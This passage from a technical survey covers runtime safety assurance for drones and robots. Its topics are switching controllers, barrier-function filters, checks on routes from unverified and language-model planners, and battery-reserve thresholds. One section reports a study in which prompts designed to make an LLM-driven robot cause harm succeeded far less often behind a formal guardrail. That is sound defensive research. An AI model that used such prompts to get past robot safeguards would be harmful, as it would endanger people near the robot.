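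FaSTrack's switching rule calls the safety controller when the drone is at the edge of the bound. The rule does not account for the time between checks, and Herbert and colleagues leave the problems of periodic sampling to other work. SOTER's look-ahead of 2Δ can supply the missing margin, but only if there is some room between the bound and the edge of Safe.

FaSTrack's theorem allows for this room, because it shows that the worst-case distance never grows under the safety controller, whatever value it starts from. A designer could therefore let Safe contain all relative states with a worst-case distance of up to 1.2 metres, and widen the obstacles by 1.2 metres instead of 0.81. P2a would hold, and the advanced controller could use the extra room. P2b would need a separate proof, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the distance ever shrinks.

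### What the protection cost in SOTER's flights

Desai and colleagues used PX4's own controller, which had hit obstacles when it flew alone, as the advanced controller in their RTA module. They then measured the average time the drone took from the first of the four waypoints to the last:

| Controller in command | Average time | Protection against collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller alone | 10 s | None |
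| RTA module | 14 s | Safe controller takes over when needed |
| Safe controller alone | 24 s | Safe controller throughout |

The RTA module added 4 seconds to the flight, while the safe controller alone would have added 14. This is good evidence that switching avoids most of the slowdown, at least on this course. Desai and colleagues report only averages and give no such times for the learned controller.

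They also flew the protected drone through a city in Gazebo, a robot simulator. At two points on the route they show, the safe controller took over and pushed the drone back into Safer. At a third, the drone left its planned line but was still far enough from any obstacle, so the advanced controller stayed in control. Takeovers are rare because the takeover condition depends on danger, not on how closely the drone follows its plan. During the 104 hours of simulation, the advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, in every case because a safe controller ran too late after a takeover, which is a fault in the scheduling rather than in the takeover condition.

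### Several safe controllers

A single safe controller must work in every situation, so its safe set must be small enough for the worst one. A robot following a path can recover from a larger error on a gentle bend than on a sharp one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, published in October 2026, uses this difference. Its test vehicle is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path.

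Before the robot drives, the designer prepares each candidate safe controller in two steps. The designer first finds a small region around the path where the robot settles under that controller, for every bend in the allowed range. The designer then divides the range of bends into narrow bands and the robot's possible position and heading errors into cells. For each band and cell, a reachability tool computes everything the robot could do under that controller. If the robot always stays within 1 metre and reaches the small region, the cell is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the cell and tries again. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

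While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which bends lie ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all of them. This requires only intersecting stored sets, and the resulting safe region is larger than one that has to cover every bend.

The advanced controller stays in control as long as at least one candidate could recover the robot from the predicted next state. If none could, the last candidate that passed this test takes over. During a recovery, a faster candidate may take over once the robot is in that candidate's safe region. The advanced controller resumes control when the robot is back in the small region around the path.

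The researchers used two versions of one path-following method as candidates, one set to 1 m/s and the other to 1.5 m/s. In 1,000 simulated runs for each arrangement, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. With both candidates, the takeover came at an average of 0.439 metres from the path, compared with 0.406 metres for the better single candidate. The second candidate gave the advanced controller only about 8% more room.

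Those simulations used the same equations as the proof. On the physical robot, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead failed, and the robot strayed by up to 11.44 metres. With ten periods, each candidate alone kept the robot within 0.94 metres, but the two together broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. With fifteen periods, the robot stayed within 0.69 metres in every circular test. The researchers attribute the difference to effects missing from their model and suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits.

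In a final test on an urban track, the advanced controller was a neural network trained on a human driver's commands. The prediction covered twelve periods. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres in three runs. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

The decision module's speed is the most convincing part of this work. The safety result is weaker, because the researchers chose the longer prediction by trial and the proof does not cover the robot they drove. The violations with two candidates also suggest that extra safe controllers can add risk when the model is wrong. A drone might gain more from them than this robot did, since braking, climbing and turning away work in quite different places. But the robot's error has only two variables, and splitting a drone's states into cells would take much more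 computation.

### Correcting commands instead of switching

A protection can also leave the advanced controller in command and change only its dangerous commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, present this as the second main form of runtime assurance beside Simplex. The usual tool is a control barrier function h. It works like a barrier certificate but does not belong to one particular safe controller. It only requires that in every safe state some available command satisfies

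rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number the designer chooses. The drone may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. At each control step, the software finds the command closest to the advanced controller's that meets this condition. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

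For the example drone and its wall, h is d − v²/8, and the condition limits the acceleration u towards the wall to

u ≤ 4(γh/v − 1)

At 8 m/s, and leaving out the position error, the filter and the switching rule compare as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Filter with γ = 1 per second | Filter with γ = 5 per second | Switching with Δ = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | No restriction | No restriction | Advanced controller in command |
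| 16 m | No acceleration | No restriction | Advanced controller in command |
| 12 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or more | No restriction | Advanced controller in command |
| 9.6 m | Brake at 3.2 m/s² or more | No acceleration | Safe controller brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 8 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² | Safe controller brakes at 4 m/s² |

The drone flies more smoothly with the filter because the filter's correction grows gradually. A low γ restricts the drone early, while a high γ delays braking. A value that works in one environment may not work in another. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filter with fixed, hand-tuned settings succeeded in 45% of simulated quadrotor runs in unfamiliar environments, compared with 90.5% and 88.5% for two filters that learned their barriers from reachability computations.

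Filters for quadrotors have usually corrected only the acceleration command and left a separate controller to tilt the drone. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, object that this second controller has no safety constraints. A large acceleration command may require the drone to tilt further than the controller can manage, and the drone may even flip. Their filter corrects the thrust and the turning forces directly. They differentiate the distance condition four times because the turning forces affect the drone's position only through its tilt.

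They ran 300 simulations in random courses with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles. The drone never collided, though in some runs it got stuck. They also made three real flights, with the filter running on board 250 times a second. The proof assumes that the filter makes corrections continuously, and they rely on experiments to show that the gap between steps is negligible.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) also reports physical flights, with a 38-gram Crazyflie drone that had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. During flight, its filter updates a learned model of the drone using about the last 60 seconds of data. In both sets of flights, an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position, so the control method had much better position data than it would have on a drone flying over a city.

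A filter may also have no command that meets all its constraints at once. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) finds that this happens in simulation when the drone can't accelerate hard enough. The October 2026 paper on several safe controllers adds that a filter can switch its correction on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out the motors. It also notes that for some vehicles the optimisation is much harder than a quadratic program and may not finish in time.

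Switching is the better choice when engineers already trust a fixed recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Switching also suits components whose output a filter cannot adjust slightly, such as a decision to land. A filter is preferable when the equations of motion are well known, the drone has acceleration to spare and smooth flight matters, such as when filming or flying close to walls for long periods.

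The designer can treat the filter as part of the advanced controller and put a check and a braking manoeuvre behind it. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested this with a learned barrier in simulated quadrotor flights. With the filter alone, 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision, compared with none when the check and the brake were added. The check and the brake acted in 2% to 13% of the time steps.

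## Checking routes from an unverified planner

A safe controller built with FaSTrack keeps the drone within a known distance of its planned route. If that route runs through a building, the controller will steer the drone into it. The designer therefore also has to guard against unsafe routes from the planner, which is as unverified as the motion controller.

### A clear route and close tracking

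Desai and colleagues use φ_plan for the requirement that the planner produce an obstacle-free route, and φ_mpr for the requirement that motion control follow that route closely. Separating the two is practical because the planner and motion control need different protection. Software can check a route before the drone moves, but it can check tracking only during the flight, many times a second.

The two requirements prevent collisions only if they use the same distance. If motion control keeps the drone within a distance e of the route, and every point of the route is more than e from every obstacle, the drone cannot hit anything. Desai and colleagues state φ_plan without this distance, so a route one centimetre from a wall satisfies it, although no real drone could fly that route safely.

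So the planner's check must require enough clearance to cover the tracking error. Suppose a reachability computation bounds the example drone's tracking error at 2 metres. The position estimate may also be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, so the route needs 2.3 metres of clearance on a map that already enlarges obstacles by the drone's half-width.

This bound holds only for routes that the planning model could fly, and an unverified planner may return others. If the example drone reaches a right-angled corner at its full speed of 8 m/s and starts to turn only there, it overshoots by the 8 metres it needs to stop its forward motion, which is four times the bound. The checker must therefore test the route's speeds and turns as well as its line on the map.

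### The checking procedure

The check has five steps:

1. The planner sends its waypoints, with a speed for each segment. The checker holds them back from motion control.
2. The checker confirms that the route starts where the drone will be when the check ends, stays inside the mapped area, and keeps to speeds and turns that the tracking bound covers.
3. It widens each segment by 2.3 metres on all sides and tests the resulting tube against every obstacle on the map.
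4. If no tube touches an obstacle, the checker passes the route to motion control.
5. Otherwise it discards the route. The drone continues on the last accepted route or follows one from a verified planner.

Every accepted route should end where the drone can stop and hover, because it could reach the end before the next checked route arrives. The verified planner can be simple. It might search a coarse grid of the widened map, or choose from routes that the designer checked before the flight.

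Take a segment from A = (0, 0) to B = (30, 40), in metres on the map. It is 50 metres long, and the nearest part of any obstacle is the corner of a building at C = (16, 18). The checker first finds how far along the segment the drone passes closest to the corner:

t = (C − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|² = (16 × 30 + 18 × 40) / 2,500 = 0.48

(If t were below 0 or above 1, the closest point would be A or B.) The closest point is therefore 48% of the way along, at (14.4, 19.2), which is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 metres from the corner. The line misses the building, but the drone needs 2.3 metres of clearance, so the checker rejects the segment.

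With an extra waypoint at (12, 20), the route would pass 4.3 metres from the corner and be only about 0.2 metres longer. The drone would turn by 11 degrees there. At 8 m/s this changes its velocity by about 1.5 m/s, which takes 0.4 seconds at 4 m/s², so the drone would stay well within its tracking bound.

### Why checking a plan is easier than proving a planner

The planner in SOTER's case study uses RRT*, an algorithm that grows a tree of random points through free space and keeps looking for shorter branches. A proof that an implementation is correct would have to cover every map, every start and target, every sequence of random numbers and all the library code. The checker only has to check one route on one map. For 10 segments and 1,000 obstacles, it repeats a calculation like the one above 10,000 times, and its code is short enough to verify. The checker's proof does not depend on how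 the planner found the route, so the designer can replace RRT* with a neural network and keep the checker.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that verification tools can handle networks of a few hundred neurons, while planners that generate routes from images or language often contain millions of parameters. They leave the planner unverified and sample routes from it. For each route, they compute every state the robot could enter under bounded disturbances while a network of at most 100 neurons steers it along that route. If all those states are safe, they add the route to a library. During operation, the robot uses routes from this library to imitate the planner's proposal whenever it is safe to do so.

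This method gives each route its own tube instead of using one tracking bound for all routes, and it also covers routes that the robot cannot follow exactly. It has been applied to a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and to a physical ground robot. The designer still has to supply the safe set, a model of the robot's motion and a limit on the disturbances.

However, a checker cannot produce a route, so if the planner fails repeatedly, the drone stays on its fallback and patrols less effectively. The planner can retry without limit if the check is exact, but if the check is right only with a certain probability, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad route will pass.

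### SOTER's deliberately faulty planner

Desai and colleagues tested this kind of protection with RRT* code from the Open Motion Planning Library. They inserted bugs so that some of its plans ran through obstacles, then wrapped the planner in an RTA module that had to enforce φ_plan. They give no separate results for the module, such as how many faulty plans the planner produced or how many the module stopped. The takeovers they counted in simulation cover the whole software stack. They attribute none of the simulated crashes to a bad route, but they don't say whether the faulty planner was running, so this is weak evidence that the module worked.

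SOTER's switching rule also works poorly for a planner. P3 requires that no output from the advanced component can take the system out of Safe within 2Δ, but an arbitrary planner can publish a route through a wall the next time it runs. If Safe contains only states in which the current route is clear, no state satisfies P3, and a well-formed module could never hand control to the planner.

Holding each route back until it passes the check solves this problem, because a bad route never reaches motion control. If a route fails, the computer can request another, as with the sorted list in Sha's example.

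### Language models behind a formal check

Researchers have used large language models as robot planners since at least 2022. These models can interpret instructions and scene descriptions, but they sometimes output made-up facts, and they are poor at modeling how a vehicle moves.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a formal check for a language model that drives a car. The model receives a description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". Software translates each pair into temporal logic and computes where the car could go while carrying it out. It then removes every position that another vehicle might occupy. If no position remains at some moment, the software rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, which usually means braking.

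They compared this system with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check, in a motorway simulator. Each of the three traffic settings had ten starting situations, and they ran each situation three times. The table gives the share of runs without a collision, leaving traffic rules out of the check:

| Driver | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
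|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SanDRA, assuming other cars keep their speed | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| SanDRA, allowing for all their possible movements | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In lighter traffic, the check that assumed constant speeds did worse than having no formal check. The advantage came from allowing for every movement the other cars could make within limits such as a maximum acceleration. The guarantee would not cover a car that exceeded those limits.

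This check could handle only three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. It had no rule for traffic lights or right of way. When Lin and colleagues added the three rules to the check that allows for all possible movements, the car used the fail-safe manoeuvre in about 26% of time steps, compared with 4% to 8% before. On average, the car still obeyed all three rules at once in only 20 or 21 of 30 steps, partly because it started most runs too close to the vehicle ahead.

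Checking adds little delay compared with waiting for a language model. Verification took 0.033 seconds on average, while a small local language model took 0.67 seconds to answer and GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, took 5.56 seconds. The example drone would fly about 0.3, 5 and 44 metres in those times. Even checking all twelve possible action pairs was faster than waiting for a language model. With so few pairs, the car can look for safe actions by checking them all, and it needs the model only to choose a sensible one.

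The checks used on drones have been simpler. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses a language model to write a complete mission in one pass, as a list of commands such as "take off to 5 metres". A separate program tests every motion command against a permitted range of heights and a horizontal boundary around the take-off point. It changes a forbidden height to the nearest permitted one and cancels any command that would cross the boundary.

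A preliminary experiment tested 108 instructions in eight categories on a simulated PX4 drone, including eight unsafe requests. The results do not include success rates. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained the numbers the drone needed. In missions with several steps, one undetected failure could ruin the rest of the mission.

The check could not represent obstacles or people, so it would accept a route through a building inside the boundary. It could also cause a collision by correcting a route's height. If the planner sends the drone over a tower at 70 metres and the check lowers the route to the example drone's maximum of 60, the drone may hit the top floor. A designer who allows such corrections should test the corrected route against the map again.

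Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, so there is no complete route to check. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) adds a safety filter that corrects any movement that would bring the robot too close to a perceived obstacle. These corrections can push the robot into situations unlike the demonstrations the model learned from, where it may perform badly, so the paper trains the model on more varied demonstrations. A checker that often overrules a learned route planner could cause the same problem, but it would still reject the planner's bad routes.

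### Dangers that are not on the map

All these checkers enforce only the constraints they are given, so a route can be clear on the map and still be dangerous. Suppose a person is standing at the building corner in the example. The revised route passes 4.3 metres away at 8 m/s, so a drone that lost control could reach that person in about half a second. The checker accepts the route because it treats the person like a wall. It would also accept a route beneath a load hanging from a crane, since the space under the load is empty.

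*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants it to stay out from under a standing desk. The space is free, so the robot has no geometric reason to avoid it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* states that most runtime filters check for collisions and local manoeuvres, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its mission after a command. A collision-free command can still make it impossible to reach a checkpoint, avoid a restricted area or stay within the remaining budget.

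A designer can add rules by hand for known categories of obstacle, for example by requiring the robot to stay 10 metres from people and 2.3 metres from walls. The checker then widens each obstacle by the required distance. These rules only cover dangers the designer has thought of, so researchers have tried to derive rules from the scene during the flight.

*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model on a simulated drone. A vision system names each object, and the language model outputs a yes or no for whether the object can move and a number for the size of the box the planner should keep clear around it. A grammar enforces this format, and the model can draw on a small database of safety knowledge.

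They ran 50 landings per method in each of three environments. A landing succeeded if the drone came down within 0.5 metres of its target and stayed at least 1 metre from people. The geometric planner succeeded in 28% to 34% of landings, and the full system in 74% to 96%. Without the database, the language model produced bad rules, and the system succeeded in only 6% to 12% of landings, fewer than the geometric planner managed with no rules.

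In a second experiment, the drone flew a fixed route among pedestrians and vehicles, 20 times with each method. The full system reduced collisions from 1.35 to 0.45 per run but lengthened the flight path from 54.5 to 68.7 metres. This is good evidence for giving people more room and for remembering them when they pass behind a car. The drone never consulted the language model because it had stored answers for every object it met, so the experiment did not test whether a language model can handle an unfamiliar danger. Cai and colleagues leave a comparison with fixed, hand-written margins to future work.

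### Whether the added rules are verified

The grammar in that system checks a rule's form but not whether the rule is right, so it would accept a clear zone of 10 centimetres around a child.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a formal guarantee. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies these rules to the robot's map of the scene and writes temporal-logic constraints. A formal procedure then accepts the planner's proposal if it satisfies the constraints and replaces it otherwise.

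They tested the system with prompts designed to make a ground robot cause harm. The most effective prompts succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without the protection and 2.3% with it, rising to 5.2% when the attacker could see the system's internal state. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the generated constraints, but not that those constraints are the right ones. The remaining failures came from wrong constraints. To write the right ones in some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, attacks in one group of tests succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. The system also needs an accurate map of the scene, and the researchers concede that its logic may not suit cases where the robot's motion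 is critical to safety. A drone would still need the geometric check for its tracking error.

Some of the missing verification can be done. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) tests whether a drone could carry out a mission that a language model has translated into logic. In simulation, the test caught a mission that the translation had made impossible. It would not catch a mistranslation that the drone could still carry out. *As You Wish* (2026), which covers mission planning for farms, uses one language model to write the specification and a separate one to verify the plan. The second model may catch some mistakes, but it is also unverified.

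Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that generated specifications are well-formed, satisfiable, traceable to the system's requirements, and consistent with how the system behaves. These checks can find many errors, but they can't prove that the specifications cover every danger in a street, because nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous" to compare them with, a problem that also affects perception networks.

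Generated rules should therefore be treated as unverified software. A designer can still use them safely if they can add forbidden areas but can't remove an obstacle or reduce the 2.3-metre clearance. A missing or mistaken rule then doesn't weaken the protection against mapped obstacles. But a rule that forbids too much can block every route, including the way to a landing place, so the designer has to decide before the flight which generated rules the fallback may break.

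## Landing before the battery runs out

A drone can follow a clear route and still crash if its battery runs out over the city. It uses power even when it hovers, so it can't stop and wait for help as a delivery robot on a pavement can. The battery therefore needs its own RTA module, which has to start the landing while the drone still has enough charge to finish it.

### SOTER's battery module

Desai and colleagues placed their battery module between the route planner and motion control. Its advanced controller forwards the current plan. Its safe controller is a verified planner that lands the drone from its current position. When the safe controller takes over, a landing plan replaces the patrol route, and motion control carries it out like any other plan.

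With b as the current charge, the safe controller takes over when

b − cost* < T_max

Here cost* is the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ under any command, and T_max is the charge it needs to land from the greatest height it can reach. The charge actually needed to land depends on the drone's current height. Using the greatest height leaves some charge unused when the drone flies lower, but it lets the designer compute T_max once, before the flight. For the example drone, which takes 40 seconds to land from 60 metres, this simplification shortens the patrol by at most 40 seconds.

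Because charge changes slowly, a long Δ shortens the drone's flight only slightly. With the example's Δ of 5 seconds, the look-ahead of 2Δ adds 1.4% of the battery's charge to the reserve. Checking ten times a second instead would lengthen the flight by only about 16 seconds. A 5-second period would be far too long for avoiding obstacles. Even with its speed capped at 8 m/s, the drone could fly 80 metres in 2Δ, so the safe controller would have to take over while the drone was still more than 88 metres from a wall. Δ can also be too long for the battery, since a Δ of one minute would add 16.7% of the battery's charge to the reserve.

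The advanced controller takes over again when the charge is above 85%, so the drone has to recharge before it can resume its patrol. But SOTER's safe controller lands the drone wherever it is, so a person may have to fetch it.

The safety proof would allow a much lower return threshold. With the 9.9% takeover threshold calculated below, the example drone could resume its patrol at 12% without breaking P3, but it would have to land again after about 24 seconds. Starting at 85%, it can fly for about 14 minutes at 250 W.

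### The reserve for the example drone

The designer adds up three amounts:

- Landing from 60 metres at 1.5 m/s takes 40 seconds. At 250 W this uses 2.78 Wh, or 3.47% of the 80 Wh battery.
- The worst 10 seconds of flight, at 400 W, use 1.11 Wh, or 1.39%.
- The gauge may read 5 points too high.

The safe controller should therefore take over when the gauge reads 9.86%. SOTER's formula has no separate term for gauge error, so the designer has to add one, which makes up more than half of this threshold. If the gauge is right and the drone starts landing at once, it touches down with about 6.4% left. If the gauge reads 5 points too high and the drone first flies for 10 seconds at full power, it touches down with an empty battery.

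Now suppose the ground below is unsuitable and the nearest acceptable site is 500 metres away. The drone also needs charge for the flight there:

extra charge = power × distance / (airspeed − headwind)

At an airspeed of 5 m/s in still air, the flight takes 100 seconds and uses 8.68% of the charge, which raises the threshold to 18.5%. In a 3 m/s headwind, the drone's ground speed falls to 2 m/s. The flight then takes 250 seconds and uses 21.7% of the charge, so the threshold rises to 31.6%. In a 4 m/s headwind the threshold would be 53.3%, and in a 5 m/s headwind the drone would never arrive.

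A faster safe controller would lower the threshold. At an airspeed of 8 m/s, the drone would move at 5 m/s over the ground against the 3 m/s wind, and the threshold would fall back to 18.5% if the drone still used 250 W. The designer would then have to prove that the drone can avoid obstacles at that speed on the way to the site.

The 500 metres must also be the drone's distance from the site at the end of the 10-second look-ahead. In that time, the advanced controller could carry the drone another 80 metres away at 8 m/s. If the drone is instead 500 metres away when the decision module runs, the threshold must be 1.4 points higher in still air, or 3.5 points higher against the headwind.

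### Choosing where to land

A charger is usually further away than the nearest emergency site. If it is 1,500 metres from the drone, the thresholds compare as follows, with distances measured at the end of the look-ahead:

| Landing place | Threshold in still air | Threshold with a 3 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Site 500 m away | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| Charger 1,500 m away | 35.9% | 75.0% |

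Landing on the spot leaves the most charge for the patrol and requires the least knowledge of the wind, because the drone only has to hold its position as it descends. But the safe controller needs information about what is below the drone. In a city this could be a river, a sloping roof or a road with moving cars, and a place that is clear at the start of the descent may have someone standing on it 40 seconds later.

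The designer can inspect possible landing sites before the mission and choose, for example, flat roofs that people cannot reach. The drone then needs a verified route to the chosen site, an upper limit on the headwind along that route, and ways to detect other aircraft and check that the site is still free. Of the three options, a charger has the ground that the designer knows best, and the drone can resume its patrol from there without human help. However, reaching the charger takes a longer flight, which requires a reliable wind limit, and another drone may already be using it.

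A designer can use all three options in order. The drone heads for the charger at the highest threshold, diverts to a nearer site if the charger becomes unreachable, and lands on the spot at 9.9%. A wrong wind forecast may then force the drone to land away from the charger, but it won't make the drone fall. The route home should still pass over ground where an emergency landing would be tolerable.

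Unverified software can still decide whether to recharge early. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) describes a design for a drone that chases deer away. A learned agent chooses whether to continue the route, confront a deer or head for the charging dock. Such an agent could serve as the advanced controller, with a battery module as a backup in case it heads for the dock too late.

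### Why the remaining energy is hard to know

Engineers have to infer a battery's charge because no sensor measures it directly. *Battery-SOC Estimation for Hybrid-Power UAVs Using Fast-OCV Curve with Unscented Kalman Filters* explains that the estimate depends on temperature, the rate of discharge and the battery's efficiency. The simplest method is coulomb counting, which adds up the current flowing out of the battery and subtracts the total from the initial charge. An error in the initial charge affects every later estimate, and small errors in the current sensor accumulate during the flight.

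Voltage is another sign of how much charge remains. It falls gradually as the battery empties, but it also drops temporarily when the motors draw more power, as *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) describes. A gauge based on voltage alone may therefore read too low during a hard climb and recover when the motors stop. If the return threshold were only slightly above the takeover threshold, a drone that had just landed might take off again without recharging.

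The temporary drop gets worse towards the end of a flight. In the battery model of *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026), internal resistance rises as the charge gets low, so the same current causes a larger loss of voltage. The motors may lack enough power before the charge reaches zero. *A Modular Energy Aware Framework for Multicopter Modeling in Control and Planning* (2025) uses a model that stops the discharge after 85% of the charge is used, to protect the battery. If the example drone's gauge counted the last 15% as available, the threshold for landing on the spot would have to be 24.9% instead of 9.9%. The designer should therefore set the gauge's zero at the point where the drone can no longer fly safely.

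An old battery holds less energy than a new one, and the number of flights isn't enough to determine its age. *Motion-Specific Battery Health Assessment for Quadrotors Using High-Fidelity Battery Models* (2026) used current profiles from real flights and found that flights with the same average energy use can age a battery differently. NASA engineers who worked on a two-minute warning for electric aircraft concluded that the warning depends on the battery's age and expected future use as well as its present charge. For the example drone, two minutes of flight at 250 W use 10.4% of a new battery's capacity and a larger share of an old one's.

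Payload can have an even larger effect. *Feasibility and Operational Limits of a Minimum-Cost Indirect UAV Thermal Sensing Workflow* reports that a small drone hovered for about 25 minutes without a payload and 14 minutes 40 seconds with a thermal camera and its mount hanging underneath. It lasted about 13 minutes when it also climbed to 120 metres and had to steady itself. If the example drone lost endurance in the same proportion as in the hover test, its hover power would rise from 250 W to about 426 W. That is more than the 400 W the designer allowed for the worst case, so the reserve would no longer be valid.

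### How large the errors are

Researchers can predict a drone's power use quite accurately when they know its weight and propellers. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021) combines models of the aerodynamics, motors and battery. In real experiments, its power predictions had an average error of 2.5%, and its voltage predictions were off by 61 millivolts. A 2.5% error in the energy needed to land would change the example drone's threshold by less than 0.1 points, so a better power model would help little when the battery gauge can be wrong by 5 points.

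Some battery gauges are more accurate than the example drone's. *Maximizing energy efficiency in drones through accurate state of charge estimation* compares coulomb counting with an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly corrects a battery model's prediction with new measurements. The filter was more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.78%. If the example drone's gauge were never wrong by more than 0.78%, the threshold for landing on the spot would fall from 9.9% to 5.6%. But root-mean-square error is a kind of average, and individual errors can be much larger. The safety proof needs an upper limit on the error that also holds for cold and ageing batteries.

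Recorded flights are a good way to look for that limit. *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters* describes how NASA researchers replayed the voltage, current and temperature from flights to assess two programs that predicted the remaining flying time. A designer can do the same with the drone's own batteries and record the largest overestimate. Di Nisio, Avanzini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Battery Testing and Discharge Model Validation for Electric Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAV)* that an overestimate can make a vehicle run out of energy, while an underestimate only makes it operate less efficiently.

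Remaining time is harder to use than remaining charge because it also depends on how the aircraft will fly. A developer of an electric Beaver, a small propeller aircraft, reports in Aerospace America that slight changes in engine power alter the remaining time shown to the pilot so much that it has not been helpful. SOTER's test avoids this instability by using the worst-case power for the look-ahead and a fixed energy allowance for the landing, so a brief change in throttle does not alter the reserve.

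*Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System* describes NASA trials that used two alarms. The first signalled the pilot to prepare for landing when the predicted remaining flying time fell to two minutes. The second went off when the battery's charge fell below a set limit. The second alarm helps when the prediction is too optimistic, although a bad charge estimate could affect both alarms.

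### Fixed percentages and calculated thresholds

Autopilots have long had a simple form of this protection. *Battery Failsafe*, a manual page for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, recommends acting when 20% of the battery's capacity remains and describes a separate voltage trigger. The drone operator DroneUp has had its aircraft start returning home at 30%, with a further step at 11%.

A fixed percentage does not account for distance. If the example drone starts back at 20% and keeps its full reserve, it can cover 584 metres in still air but only 234 metres against a 3 m/s headwind. At 30%, the figures are 1,160 and 464 metres. Under the 30% rule, the drone could not reach the site 500 metres upwind without using its reserve, but would waste a fifth of the battery if it were directly above its landing place. A fixed level is safe only if the designer calculates it for the farthest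 point of the mission and the strongest allowed wind.

The current documentation for PX4, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, describes both methods. The user can set three fixed levels, for a warning, a return and an immediate landing. The recommended setting adds a distance-aware return, which works as follows:

1. PX4 estimates how long the return will take along the planned path, including any climb, the descent and the landing.
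2. It adds a safety margin.
3. It estimates the remaining flight time from the charge, the battery's capacity and the average current.
4. If the remaining time is no longer than the time needed, the drone returns.

Once the return has begun, PX4 does not cancel it if the estimate improves. With one setting, it also compares the time to get home with the time to reach the closest eligible rally point (an alternative landing place) and uses the shorter one.

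This rule is much better than a fixed percentage, but it doesn't prove that the drone will arrive. The average current describes how the drone has been flying, while SOTER's test allows for the most power the drone could use before the next check. A drone that has hovered for ten minutes may need much more current to fly home into the wind.

The distance-aware return never triggers if PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, and PX4 does not warn the user that this protection is missing. The estimate can be missing, for example, because nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. The drone then has only the fixed levels, so the designer should make a valid estimate a condition for take-off. Rally points also need a check, because PX4 does not test them against the inner boundary of its permitted flying area. A drone flying to a rally point outside that boundary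 can set off another protective action, such as stopping to hover, while its battery drains.

### Guaranteeing the return to a charger

A calculated threshold requires a formula for the cost of getting home. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Eclares*, use simulation instead. Their filter, eware, accepts a piece of the mission only if the drone could fly it and still reach the charger:

1. Every 2 seconds, eware takes the next 2 seconds of the planned mission and adds a path to the charger.
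2. It simulates the drone and its battery along the whole trajectory.
3. If the charge stays at or above zero and the drone reaches the charger, this becomes the committed trajectory, the one the drone follows.
4. Otherwise the drone keeps to the last committed trajectory, which already ends at the charger.

The drone therefore always has a return path that passed the test. The method checks only what the drone is about to do, so it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible command. But the guarantee holds only if the drone follows the trajectory and the battery model is right. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) presents eware as an application of gatekeeper, a general method for committing only to trajectories that end safely.

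Naveed and colleagues tested eware on a simulated quadrotor in an area 20 metres square. The drone returned with 3% of its charge left, give or take a percentage point, while a drone without the filter flew on until it crashed. The leftover charge came from the interval between checks, and they suggest reducing this charge by checking more often. On a real drone that would be a mistake, because with the example's 5-point gauge error, a drone predicted to land with 3% could run out on the way. They left wind and other disturbances to future work.

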